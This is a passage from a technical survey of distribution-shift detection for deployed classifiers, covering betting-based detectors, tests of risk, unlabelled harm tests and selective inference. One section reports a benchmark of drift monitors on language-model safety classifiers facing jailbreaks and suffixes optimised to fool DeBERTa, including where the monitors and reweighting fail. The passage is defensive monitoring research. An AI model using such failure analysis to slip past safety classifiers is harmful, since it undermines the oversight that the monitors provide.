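A bettor who starts just after the change has lost nothing, but her share is small. If the change comes after t₀ normal photographs, she needs about ln t₀ + 2 ln ln t₀ + 0.4 in extra log-wealth to reach the alarm threshold. This is 12.9 after 4,000 photographs, when her share is about one part in 400,000, and 13.7 after 8,000. A constant bet placed from the first photograph instead loses log-wealth in proportion to t₀, so its expected delay grows linearly with t₀.

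Each bettor also has to decide how much to bet, and in which direction. The charge in the conditional martingale's payoff b(η, p) is proportional to |η|, so the payoff has a kink at η = 0 that complicates the usual optimisation methods. Shaer and colleagues needed a smoothing constant, a limit on the bet, a cutoff for small bets and a warm-up period. Liu and colleagues avoid all four by treating the bet as an investment in three assets:

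- Cash always pays 1.
- The "up" asset pays b(1, p), so it gains when scores are unusually high.
- The "down" asset pays b(−1, p), so it gains when scores are unusually low.

A positive bet η is the same as putting a fraction η of wealth in the up asset and the rest in cash. For example, with the 1,000 reference photographs and confidence band used earlier, a photograph with p = 0.9 multiplies money in the up asset by 1.66 and money in the down asset by 0.18. A bettor with half her wealth in cash and half in the up asset therefore multiplies her wealth by 1.33, the same as betting η = ½.

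Each bettor can then use the universal portfolio, which Thomas Cover introduced in 1991. It spreads her money over every possible division among the three assets and lets each part grow separately. After m steps, her wealth is at least 1/(2m + 1) of what the best constant division would have earned, whatever the data. After 50 steps, her log-wealth is therefore at most ln 101, or about 4.6, below that of the best constant division. The only settings left to choose are the error levels α and δ.

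### Why late changes take longer to detect

Liu and colleagues prove that any detector with a bound on ever raising a false alarm must pay a cost of order ln t₀, even if it knows P and Q exactly. Their argument divides the steps from t to 2t into windows of length d:

1. The first alarm can fall in only one window, so the false-alarm probabilities of the windows add up to at most α. With about t/d windows, at least one has a probability of at most about αd/t.
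2. Suppose the change happens at the start of that window. To detect it within d steps with probability one half, the d new observations must raise the probability of an alarm in the window from αd/t to one half.
3. The information in d observations is d times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, which is the average of ℓₜ after the change. Raising the probability that far takes information of at least about ½ ln(t/(αd)) − ln 2.

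In the fogged-lens example, the divergence is ½. With α = 5%, t = 10,000 and d = 5, there are 2,000 windows, and one of them has a false-alarm probability of at most 0.000025. Step 3 requires information of 4.6, but five observations provide only 5 × ½ = 2.5. So no detector can have an even chance of raising the alarm within five photographs for every change time between 10,000 and 20,000. The required information grows with ln t, so d must too.

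This argument does not apply to detectors that control only the average run length, because their false-alarm probabilities can add up without limit. Their worst-case delay does not depend on t₀. They suit an operator who can easily check an alarm and restart the monitor. If an alarm is disruptive, for example because it shuts down a service, bounding the probability of ever raising a false one is worth the longer delay.

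### Measured delays

Liu and colleagues compared their detector with a standard conformal martingale and with the conditional martingale of Shaer and colleagues. In simulations, scores were standard normal until t₀, after which their mean either jumped by one standard deviation or drifted upward by 0.015 per step. The table gives median delays over 100 runs.

| Change | t₀ | Restarting portfolio | Conditional martingale | Standard martingale |
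|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| Jump | 600 | 48 | 73 | 84 |
| Jump | 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |
| Drift | 0 | 65 | 64 | 67 |
| Drift | 600 | 81 | 98 | 104 |
| Drift | 4,000 | 88 | 179 | 197 |

The older monitors were slow because they had learned to bet almost nothing before the change, and they took many steps to increase their bets again. Lost wealth was not the cause, since the median log-wealth of every method was between −1 and 0 at the time of the change.

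On ImageNet-C, the collection of artificially corrupted photographs, the tests used up to 8,000 clean images before switching to the most severe level of each corruption. With 1,000 reference images and a change after 8,000 clean images, the median delay was 51 images for the restarting portfolio and 245 for the conditional martingale. The restarting portfolio detected 82% of changes within 100 images, and neither of the older monitors detected any that quickly. With other reference sizes, it was 3.4 to 5.3 times as fast as the conditional martingale when the change came after 8,000 clean images. The older monitors did better only when the change came after 125 clean images, because their warm-up had prevented early losses. Digital corruptions were the hardest for every method and showed the smallest improvement.

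These experiments support the slow growth of the delay with t₀, but the explicit bound on the delay is far too loose for planning. For a jump of one standard deviation after 4,000 observations, the bound is almost 16,000 steps, while the median delay in simulation was 54. Like the conditional martingale, the detector also misses very small shifts. Memory use limits the length of the stream. The faster of two implementations processed 12,000 observations in 43 seconds on one processor core, but on a machine with 32 GiB of memory it can handle only roughly 20,000, or 100 days of the wildlife operator's photographs.

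### Locating the change

After an alarm, the operator needs to know which photographs to discard. CUSUM estimates the change time as the last time its sum was at zero. In the example, this is the fourth photograph, which is correct. But the nine scores are only 1.6 times less likely under a change after the second photograph. A confidence set for the change time shows this uncertainty and contains the true time with probability at least 1 − α.

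One way to build such a set is to test every candidate time t. The null hypothesis is that the change happened just after t, with the observations up to t exchangeable among themselves, the later ones exchangeable among themselves, and the two groups independent. If t is correct, conformal p-values computed separately within each group are uniform. Otherwise, one group contains data from both sides of the change, and its p-values tend not to be uniform. The confidence set consists of every t that the test does not reject. It requires no correction for the number of candidates, because only one is true and the test rejects it with probability at most α.

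Dandapanthula and Ramdas introduced the first method of this kind in 2025 that is valid for finite samples without assuming particular distributions. A set containing every possible time would be valid but useless, so Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values*, studied the size of the sets and how far p-values depart from uniformity after a change. This departure has a simple form for the first observation after the change. Given all the values but not their order, the probability that a particular value is the newest is proportional to its likelihood ratio q/p. If four values have ratios 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, these probabilities are 12.5%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%, whereas under exchangeability each would be 25%.

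Bhattacharyya and Ramdas state the same formula for every later observation, but this is wrong. For three values with ratios 1, 1 and 2, where only the first observation came before the change, their formula gives the value with ratio 2 a probability of 1/2 of being the newest, but direct calculation gives 2/5. The departure from uniformity shrinks as shifted data fill the pool, but if a fixed share of the data precedes the change, it does not vanish in large samples and still provides a usable signal. Proofs that rely on the formula need to be corrected.

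These confidence sets are for a dataset of fixed size. An operator who stops at an alarm has let the data decide the sample size, and the alarm may be false, in which case there is no change to locate. Saha and Ramdas constructed confidence sets for use after sequential detection in 2025, but their method needs parametric assumptions about the distributions. (A p-value for a change found by search needs its own correction.)

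### A benchmark on safety classifiers

The single-author preprint *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, June 2026) measured detection delays for safety classifiers, which score prompts to a language model for harmfulness. The four classifiers were DeBERTa and Text-Moderation (86 million parameters each), Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) and ShieldGemma (9 billion). Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts from one of five sources, such as paraphrased harmful requests, public jailbreaks, or harmful prompts with suffixes optimised to fool DeBERTa. Each classifier was paired with each source and run with 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for a total of 800 combinations.

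The monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. To set the alarm threshold, Leong took the largest statistic from each of 50 streams without a shift and used the 97th percentile of those values. A cell counted as a detection only if the alarm came after the shift began and the monitor raised no alarm on a paired stream without a shift. The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 cells (86.8%). It eventually raised an alarm on every shifted stream, so the other 106 cells failed because of false alarms. In 68 cells the alarm came before the shift began, and in 45 the monitor raised an alarm on the paired stream. Seven cells had both problems.

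With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Across both window sizes, the average for each pair of classifier and shift ranged from 23.5 prompts for DeBERTa on jailbreaks to 93.9 for Llama Guard on prompts in Singlish. Paraphrases took longer to detect with the two large classifiers (70 and 86 prompts) than with the small ones (28 and 35), so the delay measured on one classifier is a poor guide to the delay on another. The task was fairly easy, because the shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless. The results do not show that the monitor can detect a loss of accuracy.

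The sliding-window thresholds have no anytime guarantee, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the stream. Leong also tried 50 overlapping conformal martingales, starting a new one at each step and retiring the oldest. False-alarm rates were at most 1% in the tests, but the theoretical argument covers only 50 steps because each replacement adds new starting capital.

The thresholds were also sensitive to the mix of harmless traffic. When Leong replaced the uniform reference prompts with 3,768 prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixed traffic reduced it to 2.6%. As in the wildlife operator's night-time problem, the monitor had correctly detected a change in the distribution, but the new traffic was harmless.

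CUSUM looked better than the sliding window at detecting a small, steady share of harmful prompts. In a simulation, CUSUM detected a 4% share at least 80% of the time, after about 930 prompts, while the sliding window reached that detection rate only at a 20% share. However, the simulation drew scores from a clipped normal distribution and started each detector at the moment of the change. On mixed traffic, CUSUM's false-alarm rate was about 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong did not resolve the conflict.

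Finally, Leong tried to repair the classifiers' prediction sets after an alarm. A prediction set contains every label that a conformal method does not rule out. Coverage is the share of sets that contain the true label, and the target was 90%. After the shift to paraphrases, coverage fell to 17.5% for Llama Guard and 39.5% for DeBERTa. Reweighting the calibration data by estimated density ratios raised DeBERTa's coverage to 78.5% but Llama Guard's only to 19%.

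The reweighting failed for every classifier except DeBERTa because the model that estimated the density ratios separated old from new data perfectly. It gave every calibration point the minimum weight of 0.1, and equal weights change almost nothing. Equal weights also put the effective sample size at its maximum of 300, so an operator who watched only for low values would have missed the failure. Compressing the classifiers' internal features to 32 dimensions before estimating the ratios raised coverage on jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, but Leong did not test this remedy on the other shifts. Even perfect density ratios for the inputs would not have guaranteed 90% coverage, because the calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the labels had changed along with the inputs.

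## Testing whether a shift does harm

The tests described so far detect changes in the data, but the operator mainly wants to know whether the classifier still works. Suppose a classifier tells wolves from dogs by an ear measurement, which is −1 for every wolf and +1 for every dog, and labels an animal a dog if the measurement is above 0. Photographs also vary in brightness, with a standard deviation of 20 units. A new camera that adds 40 units of brightness to every photograph leaves accuracy at 100%. A slightly warped lens that lowers the ear measurement by 1.5 makes the classifier label every dog a wolf, so accuracy falls to 50% if half the animals are dogs. A kernel test with the median rule easily detects the extra brightness, but it may miss the change in the ear measurement because brightness dominates the distances between photographs.

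The same shift can be harmless in one problem and harmful in another. A simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* uses two normally distributed classes whose centres are two standard deviations apart. The classifier is optimal for data in which 25% of points belong to class 1. If that share increases to 75%, the classifier's error rate rises from 12.7% to 26.0%. With the centres four standard deviations apart, the same change would raise the error rate only from 1.9% to 3.5%.

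### A test of risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test the risk, which is the expected value of a loss such as the error rate. Their null hypothesis is that the risk after deployment, R_T, exceeds the risk on the source (reference) distribution, R_S, by at most a tolerance ε that the operator chooses:

R_T ≤ R_S + ε.

The test needs correct labels for the new data, though they may arrive late. It works as follows:

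1. Use labelled reference data to compute an upper confidence bound U on R_S, which is too low with probability at most δ_S.
2. After each new label, compute a lower confidence bound L on R_T. The bound is time-uniform, meaning that the probability that it ever exceeds R_T is at most δ_T.
3. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε.

If the null hypothesis is true and both bounds are correct, L cannot exceed U + ε. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to be wrong, which has probability at most δ_S + δ_T.

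Suppose the classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 reference photographs, and the operator sets ε to 5 percentage points and both δ_S and δ_T to 2.5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives U = 0.10 + √(ln 40 / 2,000), or 14.3%, and adding ε gives an alarm threshold of 19.3%.

The lower bound comes from a bet. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the classifier mislabels new photograph i and 0 otherwise, and let r be the true error rate. A bettor whose wealth after t photographs is exp(λ Σ(Zᵢ − r) − tλ²/8) does not expect to gain, for any fixed λ > 0. By Ville's inequality, her wealth ever reaches 40 with probability at most 2.5%. Rearranging gives a bound that holds at all times simultaneously:

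r ≥ (observed error rate) − ln 40 / (λt) − λ/8.

With λ = 0.172 and an observed error rate of 24% throughout, the bound rises as labels accumulate:

| Labelled new photographs | Deduction | Lower bound | Alarm at 19.3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.9 points | 11.1% | No |
| 500 | 6.4 points | 17.6% | No |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 19.7% | Yes |

The alarm comes after about 840 photographs. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses, which is small when errors are rare. In their simulation with 1,000 reference points, these bounds added only about 2.5 points to the observed source risk. For each candidate error rate m, one of these bounds uses a bettor who bets that the true rate is higher than m. The lower bound is the smallest m whose bettor has not yet reached the target wealth.

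The guarantee requires a bounded loss and independent observations, but it holds for any kind of shift. Photographs of the same animal taken in a burst are not independent. If rangers label only some of the photographs, they need to choose those at random, because labelling only the easy ones would hide errors.

If the error rate drifts, the test applies to the running risk, the average risk since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect late changes. Suppose the classifier has a 10% error rate for 10,000 photographs and a 40% error rate after that. The running risk does not exceed 15% until another 2,000 photographs, so the null hypothesis is still true until then. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step, which makes the average run length at least 1/(δ_S + δ_T) but no longer bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

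They also tried the method on a network trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. They blurred the test digits, overlaid them with a zigzag or translated them (shifted and distorted them). Only translation consistently set off the alarm, although it is arguably the mildest of the three changes to a person.

### Harm that conformal martingales miss

In the two-class simulation above, the share of class 1 jumped from 25% to 75% after 100 observations. Conformal martingales usually missed this early shift, although it reduced accuracy by more than 10%. Their score used the true labels and fell when the classifier did badly, so missing labels do not explain the misses. As described earlier, shifted data soon make up most of the pool that new scores are ranked against.

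The martingales also behaved similarly on benign and harmful gradual drift. In one stream, which Podkopaev and Ramdas classed as benign, the share of class 1 rose slowly from 10% to 45%, with error rates between 9% and 18%. In another, which they classed as harmful, it rose from 50% to 85%, with error rates between 19% and 29%. The martingales consistently detected only a faster drift, from 10% to 90%. These results cover one score and one way of betting, so other martingales may do better, but no choice of bet lets users set a conformal martingale's tolerance in terms of accuracy.

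### What no unlabelled test can detect

Labels are often unavailable when a model predicts something that happens much later, such as whether a borrower will default. Several methods try to detect harm from the inputs alone, but all of them require an assumption about the labels.

Suppose a classifier labels dark animals wolves and light ones dogs, and is right 95% of the time. In two possible futures the photographs are identical, but in one the labels depend on coat colour as before, and in the other the relationship has reversed and accuracy is 5%. A test that uses only the unlabelled photographs is equally likely to raise an alarm in either future. If its probability of a false alarm in the harmless future is at most 5%, then its probability of detecting the reversal is also at most 5%, however many photographs it uses.

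Even when concept shift is ruled out, unlabelled data may not be enough to determine whether a shift does harm. Suppose striped animals appear, and the reference sample contains none. The classifier labels them wolves, but they could be dogs. Both possibilities are consistent with a fixed relationship between inputs and labels, because the reference data contain no information about striped animals. An unlabelled test can detect the stripes but not whether the classifier is wrong about them.

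### Training classifiers to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, assume that the relationship between inputs and labels has not changed, and look for inputs whose labels the training data do not determine. Their method, Detectron, trains new classifiers to agree with the original on the training data but disagree with it on the new data. This is hard when the new inputs resemble the training data, because changing the predictions on them would also cause errors on similar training examples.

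Each new classifier g minimises the usual classification loss on the training data plus λ times a disagreement loss on the new data. For an input x that the original classifier f assigns to one of N classes, the disagreement loss is

−(1/(N − 1)) × Σ log g_c(x), summed over every class c except f(x),

where g_c(x) is the probability that g gives to class c. It is lowest when g gives no probability to f's answer and divides it equally among the others. Ginsberg and colleagues set λ = 1/(m + 1) for m new inputs, so disagreeing on all of them is worth less than classifying one more training example correctly.

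The full test has three steps:

1. Train up to five classifiers in turn, each to disagree only on the new inputs where the previous ones still agree with f. Record the share of new inputs on which any of them disagrees.
2. Repeat this 100 times with random sets of m held-out reference inputs in place of the new ones.
3. Raise an alarm if the share for the new inputs exceeds the 95th percentile of the 100 reference shares.

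A variant compares the entropy of the classifiers' average predictions on new and reference inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues measured the power of both versions with very small samples. They tested shifts from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, between hospitals in Camelyon17 (microscope images of lymph nodes), and between hospitals in a set of heart-disease records. Each entry is the detection rate over 100 runs at the 5% significance level.

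| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 inputs | 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | 50 | Heart disease, 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% | 13% | 64% |
| Deep kernel | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% | 9% | 27% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% | 15% | 98% |

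On Camelyon17 and the heart-disease records, Detectron's lead over the other methods was much larger with ten inputs than with 50. On CIFAR-10.1, the ordinary ensemble nearly matched Detectron with ten inputs but fell well behind with 50. However, all three shifts reduce accuracy, and the thresholds were calibrated for the null hypothesis P = Q, so these detection rates do not measure how often Detectron would flag a harmless shift.

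Detectron also assumes that classifiers of the same type will disagree where the original fails, and this can be false. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulate data with one class at the centre of a circle and the other around its edge. The reference sample includes only an arc of the outer class, on the right, so a straight line separates the classes well. But any line with the centre on one side and that arc on the other also puts the opposite arc on the centre's side. If new data come from the opposite arc, all linear classifiers that fit the reference sample give the same wrong answer, so there is no disagreement to detect. A test of risk that used labels detected the failure in this simulation after a few observations.

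### Disagreement without retraining

Detectron needs the training data after deployment and trains new classifiers for every test. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both with D3M. They train the model with a Bayesian last layer, which outputs a normal distribution for each class score instead of a single number. The model averages over these distributions to make its prediction.

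To monitor a batch, D3M draws a random set of scores for each input, converts them to class probabilities and samples a label from those. It then computes the share of inputs whose sampled label differs from the model's official answer. It repeats this K times and keeps the largest share. The operator computes the same statistic beforehand for many batches of held-out reference inputs, and raises an alarm if the new batch's value is above, say, their 95th percentile.

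Monitoring only requires running the model, so it can take place on a small device or in a hospital that may not keep the training records. However, the disagreement is less varied, because only the last layer is random and the sampled scores mostly give the label the model already predicts. Nguyen and colleagues therefore draw random labels and adjust how spread out the probabilities are.

D3M provably detects harmful shifts and resists harmless ones under assumptions about the shift and the true labels. The essential assumption is that disagreement rises if and only if the model gets worse. In reported experiments on data that included hospital records used to predict death within 14 days, D3M had detection rates competitive with earlier methods and raised few false alarms under harmless shifts. But a model that is confidently wrong about new inputs will produce little disagreement, so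 D3M can miss the same kind of failure as Detectron.

### Predicting the errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) extends the test of risk by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. This can be easier than predicting the labels, for instance if most errors occur in a recognisable group of inputs. The second model flags inputs whose predicted error is above a threshold. The threshold is chosen using labelled reference data, to catch as many large errors as possible while keeping the share of mistaken flags below 20%.

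Suppose the classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 reference photographs. The error predictor flags 90 photographs, of which 72 are mislabelled and 18 (1.8% of the sample) are correctly labelled. After deployment, it flags 20% of photographs. The method assumes that the share of all photographs that are flagged but correctly labelled is still at most 1.8%, on average since monitoring began. If so, at least 18.2% of the new photographs are mislabelled, compared with 10% in the reference sample. The actual test also allows for sampling error, with a time-uniform bound on the new data.

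The assumption fails if the shift adds photographs that look difficult but are not. Suppose most night photographs in the reference sample show bats, which the classifier often gets wrong, but in winter they show deer, which it gets right. If the error predictor has learned to flag darkness, it will produce a false alarm. Errors on photographs that look easy cause missed detections.

A more powerful version compares the 18.2% with the 7.2% of reference photographs that were both flagged and mislabelled. It can raise an alarm when the error rate is unchanged but the predictor flags more of the errors, so its null hypothesis is slightly different. Amoukou and colleagues used this version in their main experiments.

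On simulated shifts in four tabular datasets, the method had 83% power, and 11% of its alarms were false. Putting predicted errors into the original test of risk gave 67% power, and 41% of the alarms were false. The comparison is loose because harm was defined separately for each method, by whether that method raised an alarm when given the true errors. The method does not need an accurate error predictor, since the predictors used here explained only 10% to 26% of the variance in the errors.

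Natural shifts were harder to detect. For each US state, Amoukou and colleagues trained a classifier on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and applied it to the other states over five years. The test detected 48% of harmful shifts, while using predicted errors directly detected only 1%. Of the test's alarms, 1.9% were false, and the average alarm came about 430 observations after the shift. In this setting, an operator could take an alarm seriously but couldn't treat the lack of one as good evidence that no harmful shift had occurred, because the test missed about half of them.

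### Ignoring permitted changes

Sometimes the operator knows which changes to expect, such as a change in the time of day when photographs are taken. The null hypothesis of Cobb and Van Looveren's context-aware test is that photographs taken in the same context, such as the same time of day, have the same distribution as before. The test estimates the MMD between new and reference photographs for each context in the new batch and averages the estimates.

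Cobb and Van Looveren compute the p-value by simulating datasets with an estimated propensity score, which is the probability that a photograph with a given context is new. Suppose the reference sample has 80 day and 20 night photographs, and the new batch has 30 night photographs. The propensity score is then 0 for day photographs and 30/50 for night ones. Each simulated dataset labels photographs "new" with these probabilities, so only night photographs change groups. An ordinary permutation test would give the wrong p-value, because shuffling all 130 photographs would put day photographs in the "new" group and destroy the link between group and time of day.

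The method requires every context in the new batch to also occur in the reference sample. It also assumes that, under the null hypothesis, the groups differ only through the recorded context. If the operator records the time of day but not the weather, a foggy week can still set off an alarm.

The context can also be the model's predictions or the mix of known subpopulations. A change in context that the test permits may still be harmful. If accuracy is 95% by day and 70% at night, raising the share of night photographs from 20% to 100% lowers overall accuracy from 90% to 70%. The context-aware test is designed not to flag this change, but a test of risk with a 5-point tolerance would eventually detect the drop.

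### Testing whether labels depend on inputs as before

With labels from both periods, the operator can test for concept shift directly. *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Lei, 2020) tests the null hypothesis that the distribution of labels given inputs is the same in both samples, while allowing the distribution of inputs to change.

The score for an input x with label y is f₁(y | x)/f₂(y | x), the probability (or density) of y given x under the reference distribution divided by that under the new one. Classifiers trained to distinguish the reference sample from the new one can estimate this ratio. If the relationship between x and y has changed, a new observation tends to have a low score. Its conformal p-value is its rank among the reference scores, counted from the lowest.

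Suppose rangers used to label 80% of a certain kind of photograph "wolf" and 20% "coyote", but now use 40% and 60%. The score is 2 for wolf and 1/3 for coyote. With random tie-breaking, the average p-value of a new photograph is about 0.3, compared with 0.5 under the null hypothesis. Hu and Lei use a separate batch of reference points for each new point, which keeps the p-values independent, and test whether their average is below 0.5. With 500 reference photographs and 20 new ones, each batch has 25 photographs, and the average is about three standard errors below 0.5.

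If the inputs have changed too, Hu and Lei weight the reference points by the density ratio of the inputs, as in the weighted p-values described earlier. The false-alarm rate then depends on how well a classifier estimates that ratio. A rejection does not prove harm. For example, if the share of wolves among some photographs falls from 95% to 85%, "wolf" is still the best answer, and the operator has little reason to retrain the classifier.

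### Retraining malware classifiers

Malware changes as its developers add functions and try to evade detection, and correct labels for new samples are scarce. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) examines whether operators can use tests on unlabelled data to decide when to retrain. It compares never retraining, retraining at regular intervals and retraining only after one of three detectors finds a change. The comparison covers four types of classifier and 20 combinations of malware families, for a total of 400 experiments.

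The detectors all monitored the inputs:

- A one-class support vector machine learns a region that contains most of the data. The detector tracks the ratio of points outside the region to points inside it.
- A clustering method groups the samples from consecutive periods and measures how compact and well separated the groups are. A large change in this measure triggers retraining.
- An MMD test with the median rule compares samples from different periods.

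Models retrained after a detected change were much more accurate than models that were never retrained. They were only slightly less accurate than models retrained at regular intervals, and they were retrained substantially less often. The one-class detector generally did better than the other two. Berruz Chungata and colleagues conclude that the detectors accurately find concept drift, but the experiments more directly support using them to schedule retraining. In this setting a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary retraining, so a detector can be useful without distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones.

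Retraining still requires labels for the new samples. The limit on unlabelled tests also applies to the three detectors. If malware authors copied the features of harmless programs closely enough, the correct labels would change while the distribution of inputs stayed almost the same, and none of the detectors would find the change.

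## Valid p-values after the data chose the hypothesis

The tests described so far assume that the operator chose the hypothesis before seeing the data, but he often chooses it afterwards. Suppose he divides a month of photographs into 20 windows, computes a p-value for each and reports only the one with the smallest p-value. If nothing has changed and the p-values are independent, the smallest is below 0.05 with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

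An algorithm that picks an anomaly, a feature or a change-point searches many possibilities for the one that stands out most. An ordinary test of that choice on the same data therefore has a false-alarm rate well above α. Statisticians call this selection bias, or double dipping.

The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of hypotheses that the algorithm could have picked. With 20 windows, the operator would need a p-value of at most 0.0025, which is manageable. But a detector that compares a photograph with its ten nearest neighbours among 100 reference photographs could have picked any of 17 trillion sets of neighbours. The corrected threshold is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the test has practically no power.

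### A single score and a threshold

Conditional selective inference instead computes the p-value only among datasets for which the algorithm would have made the same choice. Suppose a day's anomaly score has a standard normal distribution when nothing is wrong, and a detector flags every day with a score above 1.5, which includes 6.7% of normal days. If a flagged day has a score of 2.0, its ordinary p-value is 0.023, the probability that a normal day has a score at least that high. But the detector flags only days with scores above 1.5, so the conditional p-value is 0.023/0.067, or 0.34.

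| Score | Ordinary p-value | Selective p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.055 | 0.82 |
| 2.0 | 0.023 | 0.34 |
| 2.5 | 0.006 | 0.09 |
| 3.0 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The selective p-value comes from a truncated normal distribution, a normal distribution restricted to part of the line and rescaled so the total probability is 1. Out of 1,000 normal days, the detector flags about 67. At the 5% level, the ordinary test confirms 50 of those flags and the selective test confirms three, because it requires a score of at least 2.71.

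The 50 false confirmations are 5% of all normal days, so the ordinary test keeps its guarantee for an operator who counts every day. The guarantee fails for someone who sees only the flagged days, because the test falsely confirms 75% of the normal days among them.

### Selective inference step by step

Lee, Sun and colleagues developed the general method in 2016 for the lasso, which selects features in a linear regression. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for any data vector Y that is normally distributed with unknown means and a known covariance matrix Σ.

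Suppose four daily scores are 0.2, −0.4, 1.9 and 2.3, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. An algorithm looks for a change-point by comparing the means before and after each possible split, in standard errors, and picks the split with the largest difference, which here is the one after day two. The test then checks whether the means before and after that split differ at all. A confidence set would instead show when a change happened.

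1. Write the test statistic as a linear contrast ηᵀY, a weighted sum of the data. The weights η = (−½, −½, ½, ½) give the mean after the split minus the mean before it, which is 2.2. Its standard deviation is 1, so the ordinary two-sided p-value is 0.028.
2. Define the selection event, the set of all datasets for which the algorithm would also have picked the split after day two.
3. Fix the nuisance component, the part of the data that is independent of the contrast. This is Y − bηᵀY, where b = Ση/(ηᵀΣη). In the example b = η, and the component is (1.3, 0.7, 0.8, 1.2). The remaining datasets lie on a line, (1.3 − z/2, 0.7 − z/2, 0.8 + z/2, 1.2 + z/2), where z is the value of the contrast.
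4. Find the truncation region, the values of z for which the algorithm makes the same choice. The differences at the other two splits are 0.58z − 0.35 and 0.58z + 0.23. The split after day two has the largest difference, ignoring signs, when z is below −0.82 or above 0.55.
5. Compute the p-value from the normal distribution truncated to this region. Under the null hypothesis, z falls in the region with probability 0.499, so the selective p-value is 0.028/0.499, or 0.056.

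The ordinary test rejects at the 5% level and the selective test does not.

Step 3 is necessary because the probability of selection depends on all the unknown means, including those the hypothesis is not about. Fixing the nuisance component removes these other means from the calculation. The false-alarm rate is then exactly α for each value of the component, so it is also α on average.

This step can reduce power. Suppose the operator picks the highest of 20 independent window scores, and it is 2.5. With the other 19 scores fixed, the selected score had to beat the runner-up. If the runner-up is 1.8, the selective p-value is 0.0062/0.0359, or 0.17, which is worse than the Bonferroni value of 0.12. If the runner-up is 1.0, the selective p-value is 0.04. Selective inference therefore helps most clearly when the number of possible choices is huge.

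### Tracing a neural network along a line

For a neural network, the hard part is finding the truncation region. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. As z moves along the line, each unit's output is a straight-line function of z until the input to some ReLU changes sign. The network is therefore piecewise linear in z, and each piece can be handled separately.

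*Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (Cao, Dang and Vo, 2026) applies this to a detector that maps each input to a short vector and flags the input if the vector's squared distance from a fixed centre exceeds a threshold. Within one linear piece, the squared distance is quadratic in z, so solving a quadratic inequality gives the values of z at which the detector still flags the input.

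Tran, Nguyen and Vo (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation*, find the region for their detector with a search:

1. Start at the low end of a wide range of z and run the detector on the dataset at that point.
2. Calculate how far z can increase before a unit switches or the steps that rank the anomalies change.
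3. If the detector flags the same inputs as it did in the real data, add this interval to the truncation region.
4. Move just past the end of the interval, for example by 0.001, and repeat.

The search can miss an interval shorter than the step. It is also slow because it runs the network many times. On an older graphics processor, Cao and colleagues took about 10 seconds to compute a p-value for a network with four convolutional blocks and 46 seconds for one with seven.

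A shortcut is to use only the linear piece that contains the observed data. This is called over-conditioning because it also requires every unit to stay in its observed state. The p-value remains valid, but the test loses power. In the threshold example, a score of 3.0 has a selective p-value of 0.02. If the linear piece around it runs from 2.5 to 3.2, the over-conditioned p-value is 0.12, because 3.0 is less unusual among scores in that range.

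Some extra conditioning is hard to avoid because these detectors' tests often use the sum of absolute differences between an input and the reference average, which is a linear contrast only if the sign of each difference is fixed. When Cao and colleagues did not condition on these signs, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5%.

Exact tracing also excludes common architectures such as standard transformers, whose self-attention, layer normalization and GELU activations are not piecewise linear. Katsuoka and colleagues extend the method to algorithms that compute ratios of polynomials. Their software records every comparison an algorithm makes and derives the truncation region from the algorithm's code, so an expert no longer has to work out the region by hand. For a lasso tuned by three-fold cross-validation with an R² score, the resulting inequalities have degree twelve.

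### False-alarm rates and power in experiments

Four sets of experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare ordinary and selective tests at the 5% level. They measure false-alarm rates on normal inputs that the detector flagged or on changes that it wrongly found.

| Detector | Ordinary test | Bonferroni | Selective test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder after domain adaptation | 45% and 70% | Controlled, less power | 5.0% and 5.2% |
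| Deep nearest neighbours | Above 5% | Almost no alarms, true or false | Controlled, most power |
| Deep SVDD | Far above 5% | Not tested | About 5% |
| Change-points in frequencies | Above 5% | Controlled, least power | Controlled, most power |

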